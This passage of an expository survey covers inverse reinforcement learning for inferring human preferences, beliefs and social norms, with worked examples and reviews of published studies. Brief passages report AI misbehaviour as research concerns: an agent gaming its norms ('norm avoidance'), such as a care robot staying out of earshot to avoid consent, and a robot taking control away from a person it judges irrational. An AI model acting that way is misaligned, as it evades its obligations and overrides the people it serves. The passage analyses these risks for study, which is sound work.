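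Evans and colleagues tested their model on three episodes in which an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people draw that conclusion. The researchers scripted the agent's walks and asked people only to judge them, so the study did not test whether the model can recover what a tempted person values.

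In another experiment, 120 people who had first seen the agent choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for its choice of the doughnut. A smaller group who saw the walk without that history more often suggested that the agent preferred the second shop or did not know about the nearer one. An observer who sees a single refusal to help also lacks such a history.

The same arithmetic applies to helping. Suppose that freeing the colleague means giving up one parcel now for a benefit two turns later, which the player values at $b$ parcels. With $k = 1$, a player looking four turns ahead counts the parcel as $1/5$ and the benefit as $b/7$, so she plans to help if $b$ is above 1.4. When the moment comes, the parcel counts as 1 and the benefit as $b/3$, so she helps only if $b$ is above 3. If $b$ is between 1.4 and 3, she plans to help but doesn't when the moment comes. An observer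 who saw this and assumed exponential discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ would conclude that $b$ is below 1.23.

This works only if the observer assumes the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite working late nights. An observer who attributed the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them. A machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

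If the observer knows the bias, it can help them infer the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards near it, but an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward that is. Likewise, when the warehouse shelf is so heavy that only one lift in ten succeeds, a player who knows the odds will deliver parcels whether $w$ is 0 or 0.5. A player who wrongly believes that four lifts in five succeed will try to lift the shelf if $w$ is 0.5 but not if $w$ is 0.

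### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

A player who did not hear the call had a wrong belief but made no planning error. Rawat and Rust say that econometrics and IRL both assume agents maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and by that standard she may have been perfectly rational. An observer therefore has to infer what she believed as well as what she wanted.

Evans and colleagues treated the agent's beliefs as another unknown, which their model infers together with the agent's preferences. In one version of the lunch example, a noodle shop is closed. A person who takes the long way round to the café may be avoiding the doughnuts, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the walk is evidence that they like noodles; otherwise, it reveals nothing about noodles.

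Suppose a player did not help a colleague, and an observer wants to judge whether she cares about him or her. The observer starts with even odds that the player cares and, independently, even odds that she hears a call. A caring player who hears will help nine times in ten, and any other player never helps. If the observer assumes that the player heard, her not helping once lowers the probability that she cares from 50 to 9 per cent. If the observer allows that she may not have heard, the probability falls only to 35 per cent.

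How much extra rounds help depends on why she might not hear the call. If hearing it is a matter of luck in each round, five refusals lower the probability that she cares to 5 per cent. If she hears either every call or none, because her sound may be off, the probability falls to 33 per cent and stays there however many rounds she plays, since a player who cares but hears nothing behaves exactly like an indifferent one. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to change something, for example by making the call impossible to miss or by asking her afterwards what she had heard. Players in the cooking-game experiment could have missed the exclamation mark in the same way.

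### Learning the planner from data

An observer could try to learn how a person plans instead of choosing a bias in advance. Shah and colleagues tested two ways to do this, and both assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks, so the premise that the observer has only policies no longer holds. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, which excludes the anti-rational twin.

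The demonstrators were programs moving through small mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned optimally. The others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner, mapping a maze and a reward function to a policy.

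With known rewards, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 mazes until its policies matched the demonstrator's. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other mazes until its output matched the policies there. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. To score each method, they calculated how much of the maximum true reward an agent would collect by planning optimally for the inferred rewards:

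| Treatment of the planner | Average over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn it with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn it with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. That method correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, the highest share of any method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The method that learned from known rewards predicted 62.0 per cent. A researcher who judged methods by how well they predict people's choices would therefore have picked one that had learned little about what the demonstrator wanted.

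Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network as the planner reduces performance more than learning a bias improves it. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the inferred rewards for an optimal demonstrator earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. But exact planning was better only when the assumption behind it was nearly right. The appendix shows that it did badly with many of the noisy demonstrators, earning as little as 8.7 per cent, and averaged 71.9 per cent overall.

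In a social experiment, the solitary rounds that could reveal a player's $\beta$ could also serve as the tasks with known rewards. However, a player might listen carefully for a bell that announces extra parcels but ignore a colleague's calls. Her inattention would then partly result from what she cares about, and a model that treated it as a fixed fault of her planner would attribute too much of it to error.

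### How a small error in the choice model grows

All of these methods use a model of choice that is at best roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that a model of human behaviour can ever be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward function.

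Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a very wrong reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently these rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the original. For example, suppose players make a one-shot choice between sharing an onion and keeping it. Under the Boltzmann model, a player who shares 51 per cent of the time prefers sharing, and one who shares 49 per cent of the time prefers keeping.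 Their reward functions therefore rank the two actions in opposite orders, even though their behaviour is nearly identical.

An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can also put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one. Suppose that every lift in the warehouse succeeds. A player gets a bonus of 911 for the rescue but loses 100 for every later turn in which the colleague is free. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses add up to 900. The player also gives up a parcel worth 1 to lift, so the rescue is worth $911 - 900 - 1 = 10$. An observer who knows about the penalty but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 puts the later losses at only 809 and, with $\beta = 1$, needs a bonus of only 819 to explain how often the player lifts. An agent that planned with that bonus and the correct discount factor would value the rescue at −82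 and leave the colleague trapped.

This example depends on two huge rewards that almost cancel out. If the player had only a simple concern for the colleague, the same error would raise the minimum weight implied by a rescue from 0.111 to just 0.124. The theorems about discounting and transitions allow any reward function and describe the worst case, not the typical one. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a researcher may be able to avoid such errors by ruling out implausible reward functions, as long as the true one remains. For ethical behaviour, this means deciding in advance which motives people could have.

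They also report that a wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm, because it multiplies the whole reward function by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the earlier onion example, the assumed $\beta$ changed the inferred altruism weight $w$ only because the value of the player's own onion was fixed at 1, so the rescaling could only affect $w$. Keeping still ranked above sharing under all three weights, as the theorem requires.

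### Several people who all fall short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer reward functions without modelling how people make mistakes. For each demonstrator, the researcher specifies a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. The method keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

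Suppose that in the warehouse one player always delivers and another always rescues. The researcher assumes that the first player's return is at most 1 below the best possible and the second player's is at most 0.5 below. The first limit requires $8.78\,(1+w) - 10 \le 1$, so $w$ is at most 0.25. The second requires $10 - 8.78\,(1+w) \le 0.5$, so $w$ is at least 0.08. The researcher can therefore bound $w$ on both sides without assuming that either player is optimal.

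Kim and colleagues prove that the set of candidate reward functions can come close to the reward functions that make the ideal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly ideal, as long as the demonstrators' failings vary enough to rule out the wrong reward functions. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and methods based on ranking demonstrators keep a fixed error while their own method does not. One reason is that maximum-likelihood methods tend to give high reward to whatever people do often, including common failings.

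The guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. If the researcher declared that the player who never helps might fall short by 5, the upper bound on $w$ would rise from 0.25 to 0.71. In a task with an agreed standard, such as driving, a researcher might estimate the shortfall from accidents and delays. But in a social scenario, the researcher is trying to discover how far a person who ignored a colleague fell short of her own values, so the method requires much of the answer as an input.

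### Weakness of will

Economists face the same difficulty when they measure the welfare of people whose preferences change between planning and acting. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the person's original utility function seems the right one to use if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the later one if it comes from altered circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. The sequence of choices could be identical in both cases, so the economist has to decide which kind of change took place.

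Hyperbolic discounting does not settle which choices are mistakes, because the formula treats any immediate reward as the temptation. Suppose a player resolves before the game to ignore distractions and deliver as many parcels as possible. When the colleague under the shelf cries out, she drops her parcel and lifts it off him. The relief of helping is immediate and the lost parcels lie in the future, so the model can explain the rescue as a lapse and infer that she really values parcels. Most people would say her resolution was the mistake. That judgement depends on a view about how she should treat someone in distress, since her rewards are timed like those of someone who breaks a diet.

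Asking the player which choice she endorses gives the observer more evidence, but the observer still has to use judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. An observer who relies on the player's account therefore has to decide which of her accounts to accept, and whether to trust the state of mind in which she gave it.

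Classing a choice as a mistake matters because it gives the agent a reason to act against that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the best way for a robot to serve an irrational person's preferences would be to take control away from that person. If an observer classes the player's refusal to help as weakness of will, the agent will lift the shelf on her behalf and may stop her from walking past it, but if the observer classes it as her preference, the agent will walk past too. Calling the refusal weak implies that she should have helped, by her own standards or someone else's, and no record of her play can establish this because of the gap between "is" and "ought".

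## Norms that depend on what happened before

Suppose the player in the warehouse stops delivering parcels and lifts the shelf off her colleague. She may care about him, or she may owe him a favour because he freed her an hour ago. The states and actions are the same in both cases, but the two motives lead to different predictions about what she will do later. If she is repaying a debt, she will help him once and then feel free to walk past the next time.

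Many everyday norms depend on past events. A promise makes an optional action obligatory. Consent makes an action permissible until the person withdraws it. Turn-taking depends on who went last, and a debt depends on who gave what to whom and whether the recipient has repaid it. Two situations that look identical can therefore call for different behaviour if their histories differ. A standard, or *Markov*, reward function depends only on the present state and action, so it has to treat the two situations alike. For example, the features in the cooking-game experiment included no record of earlier gifts, so a reward computed from them could not reflect that a player was returning a favour.

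### A robot that needs consent

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives a small example in which a robot looks after an ill person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. At each step the person signals consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. Their wish stays the same until the next signal. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the person is now signalling consent, withdrawing it, or giving no signal, so there are six states. At each step the robot can either give care or not.

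In words, the norm is that once the person consents, the robot must give care at every step until they withdraw consent, and once they withdraw it, the robot must give none until they consent again. Kasenberg and his co-authors wrote this in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ that it holds at the next step, and $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does. The norm is

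$$\begin{aligned}\mathbf{G}\big[&(\text{consentGiven} \to (\mathbf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{consentWithdrawn})\\ \wedge\ &(\text{consentWithdrawn} \to (\neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{consentGiven})\big].\end{aligned}$$

In this logic, "until" also requires that the second event eventually happens, so the formula, read strictly, is false if the person consents and never changes their mind, however well the robot behaves. This causes no problem in the simulation, where signals keep coming, but it is an easy mistake when turning a norm into a formula.

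The demonstrator was a program, not a person, and it planned its actions to satisfy the formula. In each of 500 trials, it produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from these demonstrations, with one weight for each of the six states, and the robot then followed the best policy for that function. In every trial, the robot acted wrongly in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the person wanted it.

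Kasenberg and colleagues blame the robot's lack of memory. The best policy for a Markov reward depends only on the present state, which includes a signal only at the moment the person gives it. This explanation is not quite right for their example, because the state also records the robot's own last action. A robot that has obeyed so far can tell from that action what the person wants. The policy "obey a signal, and otherwise repeat your last action" uses only the present state and follows the norm from the first signal onwards.

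The failure has a narrower cause, an inferred reward that depended only on the state. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state records that it gave care, and chance determines the next signal. Giving care therefore has the same advantage or disadvantage in all six states, so the best policy is to always give care or never give it, unless the two are equally good. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the results. A reward function that depended on the action as well as the state could have reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour.

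Still, the robot's last action is an unreliable record of what the person wants. A robot that makes one mistake will repeat it until the next signal, so it takes five wrong steps on average instead of one. If the robot sometimes has to stop and recharge, it can no longer tell from its last action what the person wants, and no policy based on these six states can follow the norm reliably. The argument therefore holds for a slightly more realistic robot, although the simulation does not establish it.

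### Adding consent to the state

The obvious remedy is to add the person's last signal to the state. Rewarding states in which the care given matches what the person currently wants would then produce the right behaviour.

Kasenberg and colleagues reply that the designer has to know what to add. They argue that knowing in advance which past events will matter to a norm is virtually the same as knowing the norm, which would make IRL unnecessary. The designer could instead record every past event, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice, and the number of states would have no limit. The remaining option is a program that determines what to remember, as their own method, *norm inference*, does.

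If a designer includes a person's last signal of consent or refusal in the state, the demonstrations can still determine whether the robot should give care only with consent, always or never. Designers can also include facts that matter to many norms, such as who helped whom last and what each person has promised. But each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. If the designer leaves out a fact that matters, the algorithm still returns a reward function, without warning that anything is missing.

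Another limitation of norm inference is that a designer has to supply propositions such as "consentGiven". Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but point out that IRL needs features too, and that neural networks might learn to extract either from raw data. Someone has to decide which events count with both methods, but norm inference can work out which of those events to remember, while standard IRL needs the designer to supply the memory as well.

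### What a Markov reward can express

A Markov reward function can fail to capture turn-taking if the state doesn't record past actions. Suppose two players meet twice at a narrow door, and fairness requires each to give way once. A player can do this by yielding and then going, or by going and then yielding. The state records which meeting it is, but not what happened at the first one. For yielding and then going to be better than yielding twice, going must have the higher reward at the second meeting. But for going and then yielding to be better than going twice, yielding must have the higher reward there. Both cannot be true, so no Markov reward function makes the two fair policies better than the two unfair ones.

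Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an example with this structure to prove that no Markov reward function can express some tasks. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. They prove similar results for tasks that rank policies or courses of events. They also generated sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and sets that no Markov reward function could express were common.

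A Markov reward function can still make an agent yield first every time, since one exists for any single policy of this kind, but it cannot represent the norm that either order is fair and all other behaviour is unfair. Similarly, a Markov reward could make the care robot follow one policy that complies with the consent norm, without representing the norm itself.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that decides whether a given task has a reward function in a given environment, and constructs one if it does. To use it, the designer has to state which policies are acceptable, and so must already know the norm. They prove that a task can have a reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues' negative results are counterexamples, not a general test for which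 tasks are expressible.

The five axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* provide a general test of whether a Markov reward function can represent preferences over histories. Under the one axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not require, a first step may weaken the preference between two continuations, by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. Promises break this axiom. A player who has promised to help Anna this afternoon should prefer an afternoon spent helping Anna to one spent helping Ben, and a player who has promised Ben should prefer the opposite, so one of the two promises must have reversed the player's preference. A Markov reward function therefore cannot represent a player who keeps promises unless later observations still contain a record of the promise.

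Without that axiom, a designer can still define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward always exists if the other four axioms hold. But computing it generally requires complete memory of the past, which a real agent may not have.

### Inferring rules in temporal logic

Norm inference looks for a formula instead of a reward function. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

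1. Propose a formula, such as "the room is always clean".
2. Translate it into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and remembers only as much of the past as the formula needs. Add the automaton's memory to the state of the game.
3. Compute the *violation cost* of the demonstrations, which is the smallest discounted number of steps that would have to be struck from the record to make the formula true. If the room is dirty for the first three steps and clean afterwards, the cost with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$.
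4. Subtract the violation cost of acting at random. This rules out empty formulas such as "the room is clean or it is not", which everyone satisfies.
5. Count the symbols in the formula.
6. Create new formulas by recombining and altering the better ones, and return to step 2. At the end, keep every formula that no other formula beats on both cost and length.

The result is a list of formulas, and a person has to decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

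Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on programmed demonstrators in two small worlds, with three demonstrations of ten steps in each. In the first, an agent could try to bring about a good state, but each attempt had a one in a hundred chance of success. Most of the 20 runs returned only a formula that nothing could satisfy when the method used the outcomes of the agent's actions, but all 20 runs found the right rule when it used what the actions aimed at. The same distinction matters in the warehouse, where a player may do her duty by trying to lift a shelf, even if it doesn't move.

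In the second world, a robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In every run, the method instead returned the shorter rule "the room is always clean", even though each run took about nine hours when judging by actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter rule may describe the behaviour better, because it leads to the same actions. But the original rule requires the robot to vacuum, while the shorter one only sets the goal of a clean room, so they could lead to different actions if someone else offered to clean. Inferring formulas therefore also has an identifiability problem, because different formulas can fit the same behaviour, and a preference for short ones can replace a duty with a goal.

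Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a reward function would work in both worlds and that IRL would probably find it faster. The care robot would have been a better test, but they did not run norm inference on it. They write that the method could in principle find the consent norm but would take a long time. That norm has 15 symbols, compared with five for the vacuuming rule, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length.

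The method was also tested on demonstrators that followed no norm, which were programs maximising random rewards on a grid of 16 squares. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following the inferred formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This is useful for prediction, but it also means a formula can reproduce someone's behaviour well even if that person was not following a rule.

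### Contexts and constraints

Searching through formulas is slow, so other researchers have kept reward functions and added some of the structure of norms. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) separates the state of the agent's task from the *context*, which determines the norms that apply. The method infers one reward function for the task and one for each norm. It also trains a small neural network that takes the present state and context as input and gives each reward function a weight. The agent's reward is either the weighted sum of these functions or the function with the largest weight.

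In one test, a simulated waiter crosses a room to the kitchen, serving guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. There are five guests, each of whom may or may not want something, so there are 32 contexts. Adding these to the state would multiply the work of each round of planning by $32^2 = 1{,}024$, whereas using six separate reward functions would multiply it only by six. Guo and colleagues generated 500 demonstrations with a program, and their agent's behaviour came to match the program's. In a harder task with five places to help a marathon runner, the agent learned to tell when the runner wanted help, while a Bayesian IRL method did not.

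The method makes norms conditional, but only on what the agent can observe now. It also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the context, which excludes promises, because the agent creates them by its own actions. An agent could keep a promise only if the designer arranged for something observable to show that it had made one.

Researchers can also infer hidden constraints from the behaviour of experts who obey them, which *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Suppose the short route to the warehouse door runs through a first-aid room, and an observer knows that this route is worth one more unit of reward to the player than the long one. Under the maximum-entropy model with two routes, the player should take the short route 73 per cent of the time. If she takes the long route on all ten of her trips, which would happen by chance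 about twice in a million, the room is probably off limits.

A constraint can represent an absolute prohibition, which no finite weight can. But a player who strongly dislikes the smell of disinfectant would take the same route as one who obeys a prohibition, and an experimenter would have to make the detour much less attractive to tell them apart. Like a Markov reward, a constraint on the present state can't take earlier events into account unless the state records them. For example, "Do not enter if the person inside has asked for privacy" requires a record of the request.

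### Working out the rules of a group

If several people follow the same norm for different reasons, an observer can combine evidence from all of them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that assumes other agents share a set of norms while pursuing their own interests. The paper defines a norm as a function that takes a history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A prohibition rules out an action with a certain effect, such as stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a result to achieve and a deadline. It can therefore represent a debt, such as a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner within 30 steps.

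The learner starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a low probability. For each norm, it uses planning to predict what the others would do if that were the only norm in force, then updates the norm's probability from their actual moves, as in Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann choice model. It updates each probability separately because checking every combination of norms would take too long.

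The other players were three programs that harvested apples, cleaned a river and followed up to five norms. With all five norms active, the learner had accepted 83 per cent of them after 300 steps. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules the learner accepted were in force, and with one active norm this share fell to 6 per cent. Some of the errors were rules that overlapped with real ones. Others were accidental, such as a rule against moving when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions.

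After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence that farmers had to pay their cleaners was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan explain that the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, so payments often failed and the learner inferred that there was no such norm. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a farmer with a duty to pay succeeds three times in ten, while one with no duty pays one time in ten. A learner that sees three payments in ten, but wrongly assumes that dutiful farmers pay nine times in ten, will lower its odds on the norm by a factor of 6,561. With the correct rate of three in ten, it would raise its odds nearly fivefold.

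### Telling a norm from a habit

The imaginary rule about the dirty river illustrates a general difficulty in telling whether people are following a rule. If everyone in the warehouse walks clockwise, they may be following a rule, or they may all have found it convenient. Both explanations fit a record of people walking clockwise, but an observer can tell them apart by seeing how others react when someone walks the other way.

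*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use such reactions by putting a newcomer into a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The group ignores anyone who breaks an arbitrary rule, such as a rule to replace "because" with an invented word. Newcomers that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Extra components for inferring norms helped, but when the group also had harmless habits, the newcomers copied those too, even when they lost something by it. Components that used the group's refusals reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but Wynn and colleagues point out that children do so because they take the actions to be norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation.

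*NormGym* is a similar test in a grid world, with 50 invented norms. Some depend on the agent's own past, such as having to visit a certain area before sitting down, while others concern queues or shared seats. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch scripted agents and see a red cross appear on any agent that breaks the norm. It then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best language model did so in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. Li and colleagues found that models could sometimes correct themselves after their own violations but learned little from watching others, and IRL normally has only observations of others to learn from.

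Experiments with human players could use the same kind of evidence. A researcher could have a bot in the cooking game take an onion and give nothing back, then see whether players complain or stop sharing with it. Demonstrations in which everyone reciprocates contain neither reaction. Complaints would suggest that players see giving something back as a duty. If they only stop sharing, they may just have learned that sharing doesn't benefit them.

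An agent that has the right rule may still find a way around it. In his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes agents that learn by trial and error under the supervision of a program that works out which norms apply. He warns of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. The consent formula has this kind of loophole because it requires nothing of the robot before the first signal. A robot with other work to do could stay out of earshot so that it never registers the person's consent and never has to give care.

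## Several values and several people

When a player lifts the shelf off her colleague, an observer infers one number, the weight $w$ she places on the colleague's freedom. Suppose a second player cares just as much but runs for a first-aider, because moving the shelf might injure the man underneath. An observer who records only whether the shelf is lifted will infer a lower weight for the second player, and so will mistake a disagreement about how to help for a difference in how much the players care.

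Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a grounding from a value system and use different evidence to learn each. A *grounding* rates every course of action by how well it serves each value in a particular setting. A *value system* is the relative weight a person gives to the values. The method assumes that everyone in a society shares a grounding but has their own value system. A shared grounding is plausible in medicine, where people broadly agree on what respect for a patient's autonomy involves, but the researchers concede that it is less plausible in a multicultural society. "Fairness", for example, can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another.

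### A reward function for each value

The model is a Markov decision process with one reward function for each value instead of a single reward function. Person $j$ maximises a weighted sum of them:

$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{j,i}\, R_{v_i}(s,a).$$

The functions $R_{v_i}$ are the shared grounding, and the weights $w_{j,i}$ are the person's value system. No weight can be negative, so the model cannot represent someone who prefers outcomes that go against a value. The weights also stay the same in every situation, although a driver might care more about pollution in a crowded district than on a motorway.

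The weights have meaning only relative to the units of the grounding. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver chooses between a quick city route and a motorway that takes slightly longer but burns less fuel. The city route rates −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, because its total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. Halving the unit of efficiency doubles the two efficiency ratings to −3.6 and −4.2. The same weights then give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the motorway, so the driver takes the city route.

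A grounding therefore has to capture how much better one course of action is, as well as which is better. Demonstrations are poor evidence for this. If someone pursuing a single value always picks option A over B and C, an observer learns nothing about whether B serves the value better than C. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons instead. For each value, an expert looks at two recordings, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and gives a number $y$ between 0 and 1:

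$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}},$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the total rating of the recording for that value. For the city route against the motorway, $y$ is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network then learns a reward function for each value that reproduces these numbers. If the comparisons link all the recordings and the network fits them exactly, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, and every weighting of the values ranks those recordings correctly.

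Few people could give numbers this exact. The researchers suggest asking people to rate recordings on a scale and using the ratings in place of $A(\tau)$. The rating scale would then set the units, and therefore determine what every weight means.

Once the grounding is fixed, IRL only has to find the weights. The algorithm is the neural-network form of maximum-entropy IRL, except that it adjusts only one weight for each value.

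### Firefighters and drivers

The researchers tested the method on programmed demonstrators, not people. In the first test, a simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating occupants, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The simulation has 1,200 states and two values. *Professionalism* means following good firefighting practice, and *proximity* means saving as many lives as possible, regardless of the consequences. Evacuating people from an intense fire without knowing the state of the building serves proximity but not professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter.

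The program learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons. On 1,000 new pairs of recordings, the learned grounding matched the true one more than 98 per cent of the time for each of six weightings. IRL then recovered, to within 0.002, the weights of six firefighters whose weight on professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

The test conditions were unusually favourable. The program calculated the experts' comparisons from the true reward functions, so they were exact. The researchers gave the algorithm each firefighter's actual policy instead of sampled recordings, which amounts to unlimited data. The firefighters also chose their actions by the same formula that the algorithm assumes. The result shows that the two-step method works when all its assumptions hold, but the researchers say they have yet to test it on real sequential decisions.

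The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (which the researchers rated lower on faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The program learned the grounding almost perfectly, and the inferred weights led to the same routes as the true ones. Several of the weights were nevertheless wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Comparisons of random routes predicted correctly |
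|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver gives no weight to sustainability, but the algorithm inferred a weight of 15 per cent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that cars use less fuel on the faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too. When the same route is best for both values, the algorithm can't infer their relative weight from the driver's choice. It can do so only when the driver has the occasional option of a route that saves fuel but takes longer.

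Another cause is that these drivers, unlike the firefighters, never made mistakes, which reveal how much better one option is than another. Suppose one route saves 3 units of time and another saves 1 unit of fuel. A driver who never errs and splits their weight between time and fuel takes the first route if time has more than a quarter of the weight, so the choice is consistent with any share for time from 0.25 to 1.

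Different moral values often lead to the same action. In the cooking game, the other chef was always worse off, so generosity and fairness led to the same choice. To separate such values, a researcher has to design situations in which they conflict.

### Learning from two demonstrators and asking a third person

An earlier method also kept several reward functions apart, but tied each one to a demonstrator instead of a named value. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first infers a separate reward function from each demonstrator's recordings using adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. A user then guides how the reward functions are weighted by repeatedly choosing the better of two recordings of the agent's behaviour. After each choice, the program updates its probabilities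 for the weights by Bayes' rule and trains the agent a little further on the average weights. It selects the pair of recordings that should rule out the most candidate weights, whichever one the user chooses.

Peschl and colleagues tested this with programs as both the demonstrators and the user. In the *Emergency* task, an agent has 75 steps in a small room with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward function counts only time at the extinguisher. MORAL inferred a second reward function from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save people. The simulated user always preferred the recording with more people saved, and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions, MORAL's agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40.1 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a rival method, which learned one reward function from comparisons alone, saved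 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps there, even after 1,000 questions. MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, so this result does not show that its way of asking questions is better.

In the *Delivery* task, the two demonstrators have conflicting priorities. An agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people or clean dirty tiles on a grid with breakable vases. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The hand-written reward counted only deliveries. Peschl and colleagues ran the method with many users, each wanting a particular ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and most agents came close to the ratio their user wanted. No user's preferences covered vases, but agents avoided them to the extent that they followed the demonstrators, so agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases.

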